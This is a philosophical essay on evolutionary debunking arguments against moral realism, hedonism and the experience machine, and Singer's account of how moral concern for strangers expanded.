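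The tracking account is also less clear. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn, but it is hard to say what happens to one that fails to notice an independent value. The account explains less, too. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, though many of us think on reflection that outsiders matter just as much. Selection could have favoured this tendency because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. If outsiders do matter just as much, the tracking account can't explain the tendency, because it can't have evolved by being correct.

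In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. But for judgements like the one about looking after children, Street's simpler explanation seems clearly better, because it already accounts for the parents' success.

Many people seem to assume something like the tracking account without thinking about it. Plunkett and colleagues asked 196 adults about Michael, who believes in God and learns that this belief goes with a certain pattern of brain activity. Some read that the pattern came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do", and others read that it came from a defect. On average, the first group thought Michael should become slightly more confident in his belief (0.39 on a scale from −3 to 3), and the second group thought he should become slightly less confident (−0.45). Nobody had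 told the participants that the system evolved to produce true beliefs.

In another of their experiments, with 173 adults, some participants read that Michael's belief went with brain activity that usually accompanies false beliefs. They thought this should reduce his confidence in a scientific or religious belief, but not in a moral one, such as that killing an innocent person is wrong. These participants judged an imaginary man, and none read an evolutionary account of morality, so we can't infer how Street's argument would affect their own values. But the results suggest that it may be fairly hard to weaken people's moral beliefs by explaining them.

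### Joyce's narrower conclusion

The philosopher Richard Joyce developed a similar argument independently, but he applies it only to morality. He thinks moral judgements are meant to apply to people whatever they want. If stealing is wrong, for example, it is wrong even for a thief who would enjoy it and never regret it. Joyce argues that we can explain how humans came to make such judgements without assuming that any of them are true. He concludes that people have no grounds for believing them, though this doesn't show that they are false.

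Street regards general scepticism about value as so implausible that we should reject the realism that leads to it. Joyce accepts scepticism about morality because he thinks moral language makes claims about independent standards. He can accept it fairly calmly because he leaves in place the reasons that come from people's own desires. For example, someone might have good practical reasons to keep treating promises as binding even if she regarded their moral force as a useful fiction.

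Kahane points out that if Joyce is right about what such judgements mean, and this applies to all judgements about reasons and value, then nobody could justifiably believe they had a practical reason to keep up the fiction, or to do anything else.

### Whether reasoning can correct for selection

A realist might accept that selection gave people their first values but say that reasoning has since improved them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she argues that it always tests some evaluative judgements using others. Someone who decides that a foreigner's pain matters as much as a neighbour's is relying on the judgement that pain matters, and selection influenced that judgement too. On her view, reflection can therefore make our judgements consistent without showing that they are true.

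*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) compares ethics with mathematics. A purely scientific explanation of a competent mathematician's beliefs would be incomplete if it left out her grasp of mathematical reasons. If there are good reasons in ethics too, and people sometimes recognise them, an evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs will also be incomplete.

This shows that a realist can coherently reject Street's account of where our beliefs come from, but not that people do recognise independent values, which is what she doubts. The comparison with mathematics is also less helpful than it looks. An ancestor who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, might well have been killed. It is hard to think of a similar danger in being wrong about an independent value.

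People are good at advanced mathematics, even though it has little to do with escaping predators. Street considers a similar point about astrophysics, which people can do because it grew out of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons. The ability to recognise values may have arisen the same way. Street replies that this ability would have to be highly specialised, and that such abilities, like eyes, don't arise by accident. A realist can deny that it is specialised and say that ordinary reasoning is enough. But ordinary reasoning needs premises, and the realist still has to explain why people's first premises about value were any good. Astrophysicists can discover a bad premise when an eclipse they predicted doesn't happen, but it is less clear how people could discover a bad premise about value.

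Others question how much selection explains. Kahane notes that Street's claim that evolution has "saturated" our values could refer to all of them or only to many. Since values differ widely between and within cultures, selection can't straightforwardly explain every one. If we could tell roughly how much it influenced each belief, we should reduce our confidence in proportion, but we needn't give up all of them. Some philosophers want to limit the doubt to certain values. Peter Singer uses evolutionary explanations against rival moral intuitions but exempts his own, and others make an exception for pleasure and pain. Kahane doubts that the damage can be limited this way. Hopster (2018) adds in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that realists who deny the evolutionary premise can still be challenged on empirical grounds, so the details of human evolution matter to the debate.

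A more recent dispute concerns whether selection explains any individual's beliefs. Suppose a choir admits only people who can sing in tune. The rule explains why the choir has no tuneless singers, but not why Ruth, a member, sings in tune. She may have learned from lessons. The philosopher Louise Hanson argued in 2017 that any explanation selection can offer of our moral beliefs is the wrong kind to affect whether they are justified. Arjomand replies in an undergraduate thesis, *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat* (2026), that selection is part of the causal story of why each individual has the moral beliefs they have and not others. This reply has some force because selection, unlike the choir's rule, affects which ancestors had children, and so which tendencies a person could inherit.

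### Assuming that survival is good

The philosopher David Enoch tries to explain why evolved attitudes match what is good without claiming that selection tracked value. He assumes that survival, or whatever else selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave people attitudes that help them survive, so if survival is good, many of those attitudes will favour things that really are good, even though their goodness had no effect on anyone's evolution. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third thing accounts for the match between the other two, just as rain can explain why two strangers open their umbrellas at the same moment without copying each other.

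The obvious objection is that Enoch defends people's beliefs about value by assuming one of them, that survival is good. If the evolutionary argument gives us reason to doubt that belief, we can't use it to remove the doubt. A realist can reply that we use our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable, and that no one can defend all their beliefs at once without using any of them.

That reply has some force, but creatures with very different values could give the same kind of explanation as Enoch. Intelligent bees that sincerely believed it was good for sisters to kill their brothers could assume that whatever benefits the hive is good, note that selection gave them attitudes that benefit the hive, and conclude that their attitudes are mostly right. Humans would presumably think the bees were wrong. People can find out that their eyesight has misled them, as when someone reaches for a step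 that isn't there, but no discovery about the bees' evolution would make their explanation fail. Enoch seems to show that a realist can hold a consistent view of evolution and value, but he gives less reason to think that this view is true and the bees' is false.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about knowledge. This might reassure realists who had answers to those worries.

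In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova describes the debunker's worry that evolution shaped our evaluative attitudes just as it shaped our eyes and ears, but that we have no reason to expect the attitudes to be accurate. She objects that the most general arguments of this kind take away the standards we would need to detect an error. If we may assume that survival and helping our children are good, selection seems to have done quite well. But if we may assume nothing about value, we can't say that selection led us astray, because we have no idea where the truth lies.

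A debunker can answer that people don't need to know the truth to distrust a method. Someone who rolls a die to answer each question on a form she can't read shouldn't trust her answers, even though she can't point to any mistake. This reply seems right if values are as unrelated to selection as the form is to the die. Enoch disputes that they are, so Vavova's objection is much stronger if his assumption about survival is allowed. The objection is also a bigger problem for Joyce than for Street, who doesn't ask anyone to stop believing that their children matter. She argues that realists would have to, and that this counts against realism.

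Kahane adds that the argument might also discredit beliefs about what counts as good evidence, in which case nobody could use it. But even if that showed that the argument fails, it wouldn't show which premise is false.

### What a desire could be wrong about

Suppose the virus had made Omar love the shade without giving him any beliefs about sunlight. His doctor could explain exactly how the virus did this without showing Omar that he was mistaken about anything. A belief that sunlight is dangerous is false if sunlight is safe, but no fact about sunlight would make a liking for shade false. Omar might want to lose the liking because of other things he cares about. It might keep him from playing football with his friends, or he might hate the idea of a virus affecting his tastes.

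Many desires come with a belief that their object is worth wanting. A debunking argument can apply to that belief, depending on what "worth wanting" means. Kahane points out that these arguments assume there are truths about value independent of our attitudes. If our deepest concerns are themselves the source of value, it makes no sense to object that evolution didn't make them track something else.

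Street accepts this alternative. On one version, a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after testing all her evaluative judgements against each other and the facts. It is then no coincidence that evolution led people to value things that are valuable. Selection caused people to think that breaking their bones is bad, and breaking them is bad because that judgement survives scrutiny. Street therefore keeps the values and gives up only the claim that they are independent of people's judgements. A man can still be mistaken on this view, for example if he thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment but would reject that idea on reflection. His prejudice and his love for his children both have an evolutionary origin, so their origin can't be why he should drop one and keep the other.

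A father who gives up independence has to reject the belief that his daughter would matter even if nobody would care about her, however much they reflected. Some people will find losing that belief about her importance a real loss, but the father may want her to be safe as much as ever.

If he remains a realist and finds none of the replies convincing, he should stop being confident that his daughter's life has independent value. But it doesn't follow that he should stop loving her. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that people ought to give up desires they can't justify. If that premise is supposed to be another independent truth about value, he has no better reason to trust it than to trust that his daughter matters.

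Debunking a belief can properly change a desire that depends on it. Suppose a man practises the violin for two hours every day, without enjoying it, only because he thinks everyone has an objective duty to develop their talents. If he loses that belief, he has no reason left to practise. His wish to practise was never a terminal value, because practising was only a means of fulfilling the duty. A woman who shares his belief but also loves playing would still have a reason to play if she lost the belief.

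Debunking arguments also challenge different values than a filter by origin does. Nadia's filter would have kept her love of bells because it began as an accident. But if she thinks that bells are beautiful independently of what any listener feels, the accident doesn't protect that belief from debunking. Kahane says that a random evolutionary origin would make things worse, since it is even more like flipping a coin. Street says that causes other than evolution could raise the same problem for realists, so if Lena thinks honesty is good independently of anyone's attitudes, her parents' praise might cast doubt on that belief too. If these beliefs are doubtful, it is because their causes had no connection with the truth, and that could be so whether or not the values began as means.

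## Pleasure as the value said to remain

Someone who has set aside her love of money, her honesty and perhaps her belief in independent values may think she can still keep her desire to feel good and not suffer, since it seems odd to ask what that desire was ever a means to. Hedonism is the view that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only ultimate ends. People who think about the origins of values have argued for it in two ways. The psychological argument is that people first want only pleasure and come to want everything else because it has brought them pleasure. The epistemic argument is that people can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, whereas evolution or disagreement discredits their other beliefs about value.

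### Do babies want only pleasure?

The psychological argument extends Mill's account of money to every desire except the desire for pleasure. A baby enjoys warm milk, so she comes to want the bottle, then the person who brings it, then that person's approval, and forty years later a good reputation. If reflection should discard whatever people learned to want as a means, it should discard everything in this chain except the desire for pleasure.

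But removing learned desires would probably leave several inborn wants rather than one. Innate reward signals respond to sweetness, warmth, company and novelty, and a baby doesn't have to learn that any of these leads to the others. A hedonist can reply that a baby wants them all for the pleasure they bring, but a newborn who turns towards the breast presumably has no belief about how sucking will make her feel. Pleasure may explain why milk attracts her without being what she wants, much as praise explained Lena's honesty without being her goal.

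The wish for pleasure in general may even be one of the later desires to develop. A child probably has to enjoy baths, swings and strawberries before she can notice what they have in common and want more of it. If she learned to want pleasure this way, a filter that removes learned desires would remove that wish but keep her desire for strawberries.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, argued in sermons published in 1726 that pleasure often depends on wanting something else. A woman is delighted when her brother recovers from an illness because she wanted him to recover. If she had wanted only her own delight, his recovery would have given her none. This doesn't apply to every pleasure, since people can enjoy the smell of lilac without having wanted to smell it. The earlier desire also doesn't have to be for an end, since a man who is late for work is pleased to see his bus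 even though he wanted it only as a means. Butler's argument does show that many pleasures would disappear if people wanted nothing except pleasure.

Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues suggest that wanting and liking are partly separate even in rats. The researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by its face, because rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, much as human babies do. When they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in part of the brain, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips normally at sugar. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain made other rats eat a great deal, but they showed no sign that the food tasted better to them.

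In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a metal lever appeared just before a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salty water had always tasted disgusting to them.

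Berridge's "wanting" is a pull, not a considered goal. A smoker can feel it for a cigarette he no longer enjoys and wishes he didn't want. So the experiments don't show what people want on reflection. The rats may also have somehow expected the salt to taste good this time. The experiments still count against the idea that all motivation comes from one original desire for pleasure, because an animal can lose most of its interest in food while still liking the taste.

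### Can people tell by introspection that pleasure is good?

A hedonist could accept that people want many things and still argue that pleasure is the only one they know to be valuable. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks that such differences often concern basic values and not just facts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

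1. When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error.
2. Where error is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
3. Ordinary moral intuition is unreliable, because it produced so many of the errors.
4. Introspection of one's own experience is reliable, and it shows that pleasure is good.
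5. If no other process is reliable, people should believe only that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that.

Sinhababu compares pleasure to the experience of seeing a lemon. A person can tell that the yellow in her experience is bright by attending to it, and he thinks she can tell that her pleasure is good in the same way. The same experience would be just as good in anyone else, so other people's pleasure counts too. He thinks nobody is in a position to know whether friendship or fairness has value of its own.

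Some people believe that certain pleasures are bad, which looks like more of the same disagreement. Sinhababu attributes these beliefs to other processes, such as disgust or guilt about sex. That reply is fair if introspection favours pleasure whenever people use it alone. It's less clear that introspection reveals a value. If Telemachus enjoyed the hanging, he could tell by introspection that the experience was pleasant, but that wouldn't settle whether his enjoyment made anything better, and many people would say it made things worse.

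The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection. If the value of pleasure is separate from the feeling and not part of the natural world, then direct acquaintance with the feeling doesn't give anyone the right kind of access to the value. Sinhababu avoids this version of the problem by suggesting that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O. But he accepts that this identity isn't enough, since a person can know that something is present under one description without being able to recognise it under the other.

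To fill the gap, he proposes that feelings such as hope and delight represent things as good, and that they do so accurately when those things share the feelings' pleasant character. Pleasure has that character, so pleasure is good. He does not defend this theory in detail, but without it or a similar one, introspection may show only that pleasure is pleasant, not that it is good.

### Pain and natural selection

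If an evolutionary origin discredits beliefs about family and fairness, it should presumably discredit beliefs about pain as well, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. Kahane (2014) says in *Evolution and Impartiality* that if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad. He points out that someone who removed all evolutionary influence from her views might be left with an ideal few hedonists would welcome, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

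The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied that believing pain to be bad gave our ancestors no advantage, because pain already makes people pull their hands out of the fire. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, answers that the belief could still be a by-product of our dislike of pain. Selection favoured that dislike because it kept animals away from injury, whether or not pain was bad, so the belief would have an origin unconnected with its truth.

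A hedonist's most natural reply is that we know directly that pain is bad, however we came to feel it. Someone with a toothache doesn't infer that it is bad from her other beliefs, and learning about natural selection won't make her doubt it. Kahane answers that the sufferer has direct access to being in pain and to what the pain is like, and that an evolutionary explanation doesn't threaten either, but that knowing directly that the pain is *bad* would be a further piece of knowledge.

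Sinhababu uses evolution to defend the stronger claim. He thinks selection made introspection reliable because animals needed to know what they were experiencing to learn about their surroundings, and that the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that ability. It is plausible that selection favored reliable introspection, since an antelope that couldn't tell whether its leg hurt might run on a broken bone. But an antelope that felt the pain and hated it would stop running even if it had no idea whether pain was bad, so selection for introspection needn't have produced knowledge of value.

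Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, reverses the usual explanation and suggests that animals may have hated pain before it had any use, when injury didn't yet hurt. Animals that happened to feel pain when injured would then have avoided injury and left more descendants. On this account, selection explains why injuries hurt but not why animals hate pain, and they may hate it because it really is bad.

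The feeling and the hatred may instead have evolved together, because it was simpler for animals to avoid one feeling than to evolve a separate fear of every danger. Bramble objects that any feeling could then have done the job, whereas pain seems worth hating in a way that other unwanted things don't. This objection is weak, because if selection had attached an intense aversion to some other feeling, that feeling would probably seem worth hating too. Bramble's order of events is possible, but he gives little evidence for it apart from how pain seems to us now.

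Street argues that pain doesn't support realism about value even if everyone agrees that it is bad. She asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, a patient with a broken leg could take a miracle drug and come to enjoy the sensation he used to hate. He would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it's hard to believe that he would have any reason to get rid of the sensation itself. Some real patients partly resemble him. After certain drugs or operations, they say that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them.

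Suppose that disliking a sensation *is* part of what makes it a pain. Then the patient stops being in pain when he stops minding the sensation, which sounds right. But this makes pain bad at least partly because of his attitude to the sensation, so its badness isn't independent of all evaluative attitudes. Street thinks the same argument applies to pleasure.

A realist could accept this and say that once someone dislikes a sensation, it is bad for him whatever anyone believes about it. This seems reasonable but doesn't help hedonism much. If his dislike is what makes the sensation bad, hedonists need to explain why his other dislikes don't count. He may hate being lied to by his wife as much as the pain in his leg. Jaquet suggests protecting the value of pleasure in a similar way, by making what is good for a person depend on that person's attitudes. He says openly that this would suit people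 who think well-being consists in getting what one wants, and most people want more than pleasure.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, which would suggest that they want more than pleasant experiences.

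The philosopher Felipe De Brigard wondered whether people refuse the experience machine because they are attached to the life they already have, so he reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco.

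Dan Weijers tried to remove the attachment altogether by asking about a stranger, Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Rowland (2017) changed the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that both lives would be equally happy.

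| Study | The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | Students | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up a millionaire | Students | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with far more enjoyment in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness in both lives | 81 | 10% |

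Attachment to the status quo and a wish to live in reality probably both affect people's choices about the machine. In Weijers's test of the original story, 84 per cent refused to enter. When De Brigard's students imagined that they were already in the machine and could be millionaires outside it, half chose to stay. Attachment to the status quo alone would have led about 84 per cent to stay, while a wish to live in reality alone would have led nearly all to leave. The wording of the two studies differed too much for an exact comparison.

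Weijers also tested versions between Nozick's story and his own, which give a better idea of how much each change matters. Removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break, raised the share choosing it by about 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger raised it by another 12, and neutralising the status quo added 12 more. So attachment to the status quo directly explains roughly 12 of the 40 points. It might explain up to 24 if people find it easier to choose the machine for a stranger because they aren't attached to his life.

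That attachment isn't necessarily a bias. *Experience machine experiments* mentions Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which could be a rational reason to stay where they are. The attachment also does little to support hedonism, because someone who turns down a more enjoyable life to keep her present one seems to want something besides pleasure. However, she might instead be afraid that the new life will disappoint her, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, includes such risk aversion among the possible explanations.

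The two Boris studies are more useful together. More than 45 per cent of Weijers's participants chose reality for Boris although it would be far less enjoyable, which is hard to explain if they thought only pleasure was good for him. Those who chose the machine may also have valued reality, but less than so much extra enjoyment. In Rowland's version, where happiness was equal, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. If participants had cared only about happiness, they should have divided about evenly. There was no option for "no difference", but participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it didn't matter which life Boris chose.

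Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss what they call the freebie problem with comparisons between lives that feel the same. Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, so even a very slight preference for it would decide the comparison. That seems right, and it means Rowland's 90 per cent doesn't measure how much people value reality. But hedonism can explain even a slight preference of this kind only as the result of a mistake.

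Yudkowsky gives a personal example in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace real discovery. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them, even if they were much more fun than doing the science. He values happiness, but not happiness alone. A hedonist could say, as with the father in the snowstorm, that Yudkowsky refuses because the thought of the pill is too unpleasant. But Butler's argument seems to apply, since a fake discovery would hardly displease him if he didn't already want to make real ones.

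None of this would worry Sinhababu much, because he accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive. He expects it to feel wrong even to people who believe it, just as an optical illusion looks the same after someone has explained it. The experiments therefore count mainly against the claim that people want only pleasure. His claim that people should trust only their belief that pleasure is good depends on his account of introspection.

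### An exemption from the filter

Suppose Karim decides to discard every desire that began as a means. He would not be left with pleasure alone, whether or not he counts desires that natural selection favoured. If he discards only what he learned to want, he keeps several inborn wants, as the baby would. If he also discards what natural selection favoured, he loses those inborn wants, along with his dislike of toothache, and may keep little more than an accidental taste like Nadia's for bells.

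Karim can get that result only by deciding beforehand that pleasure counts however he came to want it. So hedonism comes from exempting pleasure from the filter, not from applying the filter. The exemption might still be justified. If Sinhababu is right about introspection, Karim has a reason to trust his belief that pleasure is good, and he has no such reason to trust his belief in honesty. But that reason concerns what he can know about pleasure now, and he could accept it without asking whether any of his desires began as a means.

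## Concern for strangers

Blood donors in Britain and the patients who receive their blood never learn each other's identity. The donors aren't paid and get no priority if they need blood themselves. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, treats them as proof that people help strangers who can't repay them. Kin selection explains why people help a daughter and reciprocal altruism explains why they help a partner, but neither seems to explain why they help an unknown patient in another city.

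Singer thinks people began with concern for relatives and partners and extended it to strangers by reasoning. If so, natural selection favoured the feelings and abilities behind concern for strangers, but not that concern itself.

### From defending oneself to considering everyone

Singer starts with social animals that help their kin and return favours. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without having to justify the difference. Once human ancestors could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. Suppose a man takes nuts that someone else gathered but objects when anyone takes his. Saying that this benefits him won't persuade the group, so he says that good fighters deserve more nuts. He may have picked this principle only because he fights well, but it entitles everyone who fights as well as he does to the same share, and he will be entitled to less when he grows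 old and fights less well.

At this stage of Singer's argument, a person's reasons have to satisfy only his own group, which might agree to rob the people across the river. Singer thinks this position is unstable, because the group has already decided that "it benefits me" and "it benefits my village" don't justify anything among its own members. Defending the robbery because it benefits their society would rely on the same kind of reason. Singer concludes that reasoning leads people to treat their own society as one among many, and finally to count the interests of every creature that can feel, including most animals. He excludes trees and mountains because imagining oneself in a tree's position yields "a perfect blank".

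Singer compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. Someone who means to travel a few metres may find it hard to avoid going all the way. His main example is counting, which must have helped human ancestors survive but also led people to fractions and then to irrational numbers, which were no help in escaping predators. Singer thinks that giving reasons also has its own logic, which led people to conclusions they hadn't expected.

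Singer accepts that a society may not progress, that societies often silence people who question their customs, and that the timing of moral change is largely accidental. He claims only that its direction is not accidental. Plato, for example, argued that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks, though he still allowed them to enslave everyone else. Versions of the golden rule appear in Confucius, in the teaching of Rabbi Hillel and in the *Mahabharata*. Singer thinks this would be surprising if ethics came only from a tendency to help one's own group.

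The comparison with mathematics is weakest when someone says, "I put my village first, and you may put yours first." A proof can show that a person is wrong to deny that the square root of two is irrational. But the villager accepts the same rule for everyone, and it is hard to find a contradiction in his view.

### Consistency and caring about nobody

Singer's own method is to imagine living the life of each person affected, then choose the action that satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength. He imagines having dinner plans with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each friend would lose 2 if Singer cancelled, Singer himself would lose 3, and his father would lose 15 if Singer didn't visit. The total loss is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 if he cancels and 15 if he doesn't visit, so he should visit his father.

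To be impartial, he only has to give everyone's preferences the same weight. If that weight is w, visiting is better by 15w − 9w = 6w. This gives him a reason to visit if w is 1, but if w is 0 he has no reason to do anything, even though he still treats everyone alike, including himself. Someone who cares about himself and not about strangers could therefore become consistent by ceasing to care about himself.

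He could also become consistent by holding that everyone should pursue their own interests. Singer grants that this isn't self-contradictory but asks why a group of rational people would adopt a principle that might be disastrous for all of them. That is a fair question, though it will trouble only people who already care what happens to someone.

So the argument needs a premise that somebody's welfare matters. That premise could come from sympathy for strangers, but it could also come from concern for oneself. A woman with toothache may think her pain matters because of how it feels, and then realise that a stranger's toothache feels much the same. Self-concern has as clear an evolutionary function as sympathy does, so in either case she is extending something that selection favoured.

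A person who reasons impartially also needs a motive to act on her conclusion. Singer partly agrees with the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason can't move anyone without a desire. Singer suggests that people dislike inconsistency. He thinks they first reasoned impartially to justify themselves to others, and then came to prefer acting on their conclusions. He compares this change to one in driving. People bought cars to get to places, found that they enjoyed driving, and began going out on Sundays just to drive. If he is right, impartiality is partly an acquired end, like the interest Allport's student developed in a subject his college made him take.

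A hypocrite whose only real principle is self-interest can escape this pressure. He can talk impartially in public and act selfishly in private without inconsistency, because the talk serves his interests. Singer replies that most people would find such a life uncomfortable, since they have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to those around them. This is plausible, but it means that concern for strangers still depends partly on evolved sympathy.

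In a 2011 afterword, Singer withdrew part of his original argument. He had dismissed rival moral principles as mere preferences while insisting that one's own interests are no more important than other people's. He came to see that this claim about interests is also a value judgement. If no value judgement can be true, the claim is only another preference, and people who don't share it have no reason to accept it. He became more sympathetic to the idea that reason can discover objective truths about value.

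### Is impartial concern harder to debunk?

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason requires people both to pursue their own good and to pursue everyone's good equally. He saw no way to decide between the two when they conflict, and concluded that ethics can't be completely rational (Hauskeller, 2015). In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) appeal to evolution to resolve the conflict.

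On their view, we have more reason to trust an intuition if no process unconnected with the truth plausibly explains it. Selection would favour concern for oneself and one's family, so it can explain the appeal of egoism. It would hardly favour the belief that a stranger's good counts as much as one's own. They think people reach that belief through a general ability to reason, which was useful to their ancestors in other ways. They conclude that Sharon Street's evolutionary argument against moral realism undermines egoism but not universal benevolence.

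Kahane objects that egoism, the view that a person has reason to promote *only* his own good, is the wrong target for the argument. Someone who lived that way in a small community would probably have left few descendants, so selection may better explain why most people reject egoism. The argument fits the common, non-egoist belief that people may give priority to themselves and their families.

Kahane's main objection is that universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To help a stranger, a donor has to believe that something, such as pain or early death, is bad for the stranger. The belief that pain is bad has at least as clear an evolutionary explanation as the belief that a mother may put her daughter first. If such an explanation discredits the mother's belief, it also discredits the donor's, leaving him with a duty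 to be impartial but no view of what is good or bad for anyone. Kahane adds that the two beliefs must have evolved together, because an animal would gain nothing from putting its own good first unless it had some sense of what was good for it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to protect the belief about pain in at least three ways, but Kahane thinks the mother can copy each of them:

- They could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. She can say that reason confirms her special duty to her daughter.
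- They could assume that pain is bad and infer that evolution happened to lead people to the truth, much as Enoch does with survival. She can make the same kind of assumption about her daughter.
- They could give up the idea that truths about value are independent of people's attitudes. Evolution would then stop threatening the belief about pain, but it would also stop threatening hers.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had partly anticipated the problem. They answered that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, this neither gives a reason to prefer one theory to another nor shows that they are all false. Kahane seems right to compare this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great and then discover that brainwashing made them all believe he is great. They should then doubt that he is great rather than go back to their disagreement.

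De Lazari-Radek and Singer also replied that *believing* pain to be bad gave our ancestors no advantage. Jaquet's objection aside, the mother could say the same about her belief that she is entitled to put her daughter first. Her love already makes her protect her daughter, so the belief may have added nothing to her reproductive success.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, returned to whether egoism is easier to debunk than benevolence. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking too. Singer's early account gives this some support. It traces impartial talk to the need to win over one's group, which people would have had whether or not everyone's interests really count equally. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity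 of practical reason*, which reuses the 2012 paper's title, still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones, partly because of doubts about personal identity, but he favours a more sceptical approach.

Kahane seems to have the stronger argument about evolution, so defenders of impartial concern will need to support it another way.

### Other explanations of wider concern

Early in the twentieth century, Edward Westermarck also noticed that moral concern tends to widen, but he thought this happened because people's sympathies grew as their communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts that this happened, since groups that trade or hunt together have reasons to treat each other well. But he thinks selection would have eliminated a broad feeling of benevolence that brought nothing in return. It wouldn't eliminate reasoning, which is too useful, so a concern that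 comes with reasoning could last.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reasoning well adds 10 to a person's fitness and helping strangers subtracts 1. Someone who does both gains 9, compared with 0 for someone who can't reason. But someone who reasons well and doesn't help strangers gains 10, so selection should favour him unless the two traits are hard to separate. Singer answers that reasoning well and understanding the impartial point of view are essentially the same ability.

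Perhaps they are, but a person can understand that point of view and ignore it. Selection could have left the understanding intact and kept the motive to act on it weak. Singer reports roughly this, since 94 per cent of people in Britain didn't give blood and many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors. He also mentions swindlers who reason brilliantly. A simpler explanation may be that concern for all humanity is too recent for selection to have removed it.

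Other writers put more weight on circumstances. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think people include outsiders more readily when they are safe and prosperous, and exclude them when they feel threatened. Steven Pinker partly credits trade, which makes foreigners worth more alive than dead, and reading, which lets people imagine other lives, though he also accepts a version of Singer's escalator. Competition between groups might also have helped, if societies whose laws and religions made strangers cooperate grew at the expense of the rest.

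These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different things about whom concern should reach and when it should shrink. If security matters most, a war or a famine should narrow people's concern even if they still understand Singer's argument. If trade matters most, concern should reach foreigners who have something to sell before those who don't, and trade can't explain why anyone campaigns for battery hens. Group competition explains concern for fellow citizens much better than concern for the group's enemies. Singer's account easily explains concern for hens, though anyone who has felt sorry for an injured dog might come to care about hens without much argument.

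The history of inheritance law shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. In many parts of Europe, foreigners once couldn't inherit property. France's revolutionary assembly abolished its version of the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon narrowed the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same right. France removed that restriction in 1819, while England did not give foreigners equal rights until 1870. Singer presents this as reasoning overcoming reciprocity. But France partly reversed the reform before restoring it, and a government that only wanted foreign investment could have removed the restriction in 1819 without any belief in brotherhood.

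### How far people's concern reaches

Richard Titmuss asked thousands of blood donors why they had first given blood, and fewer than 2 per cent gave a reason that sounded self-interested, such as a belief that it was good for their health. People like to sound generous, as Singer acknowledges, so the true figure is probably higher. Giving blood also takes little time and does the donor no lasting harm, so a donor may care somewhat about strangers while giving their interests much less weight than her own.

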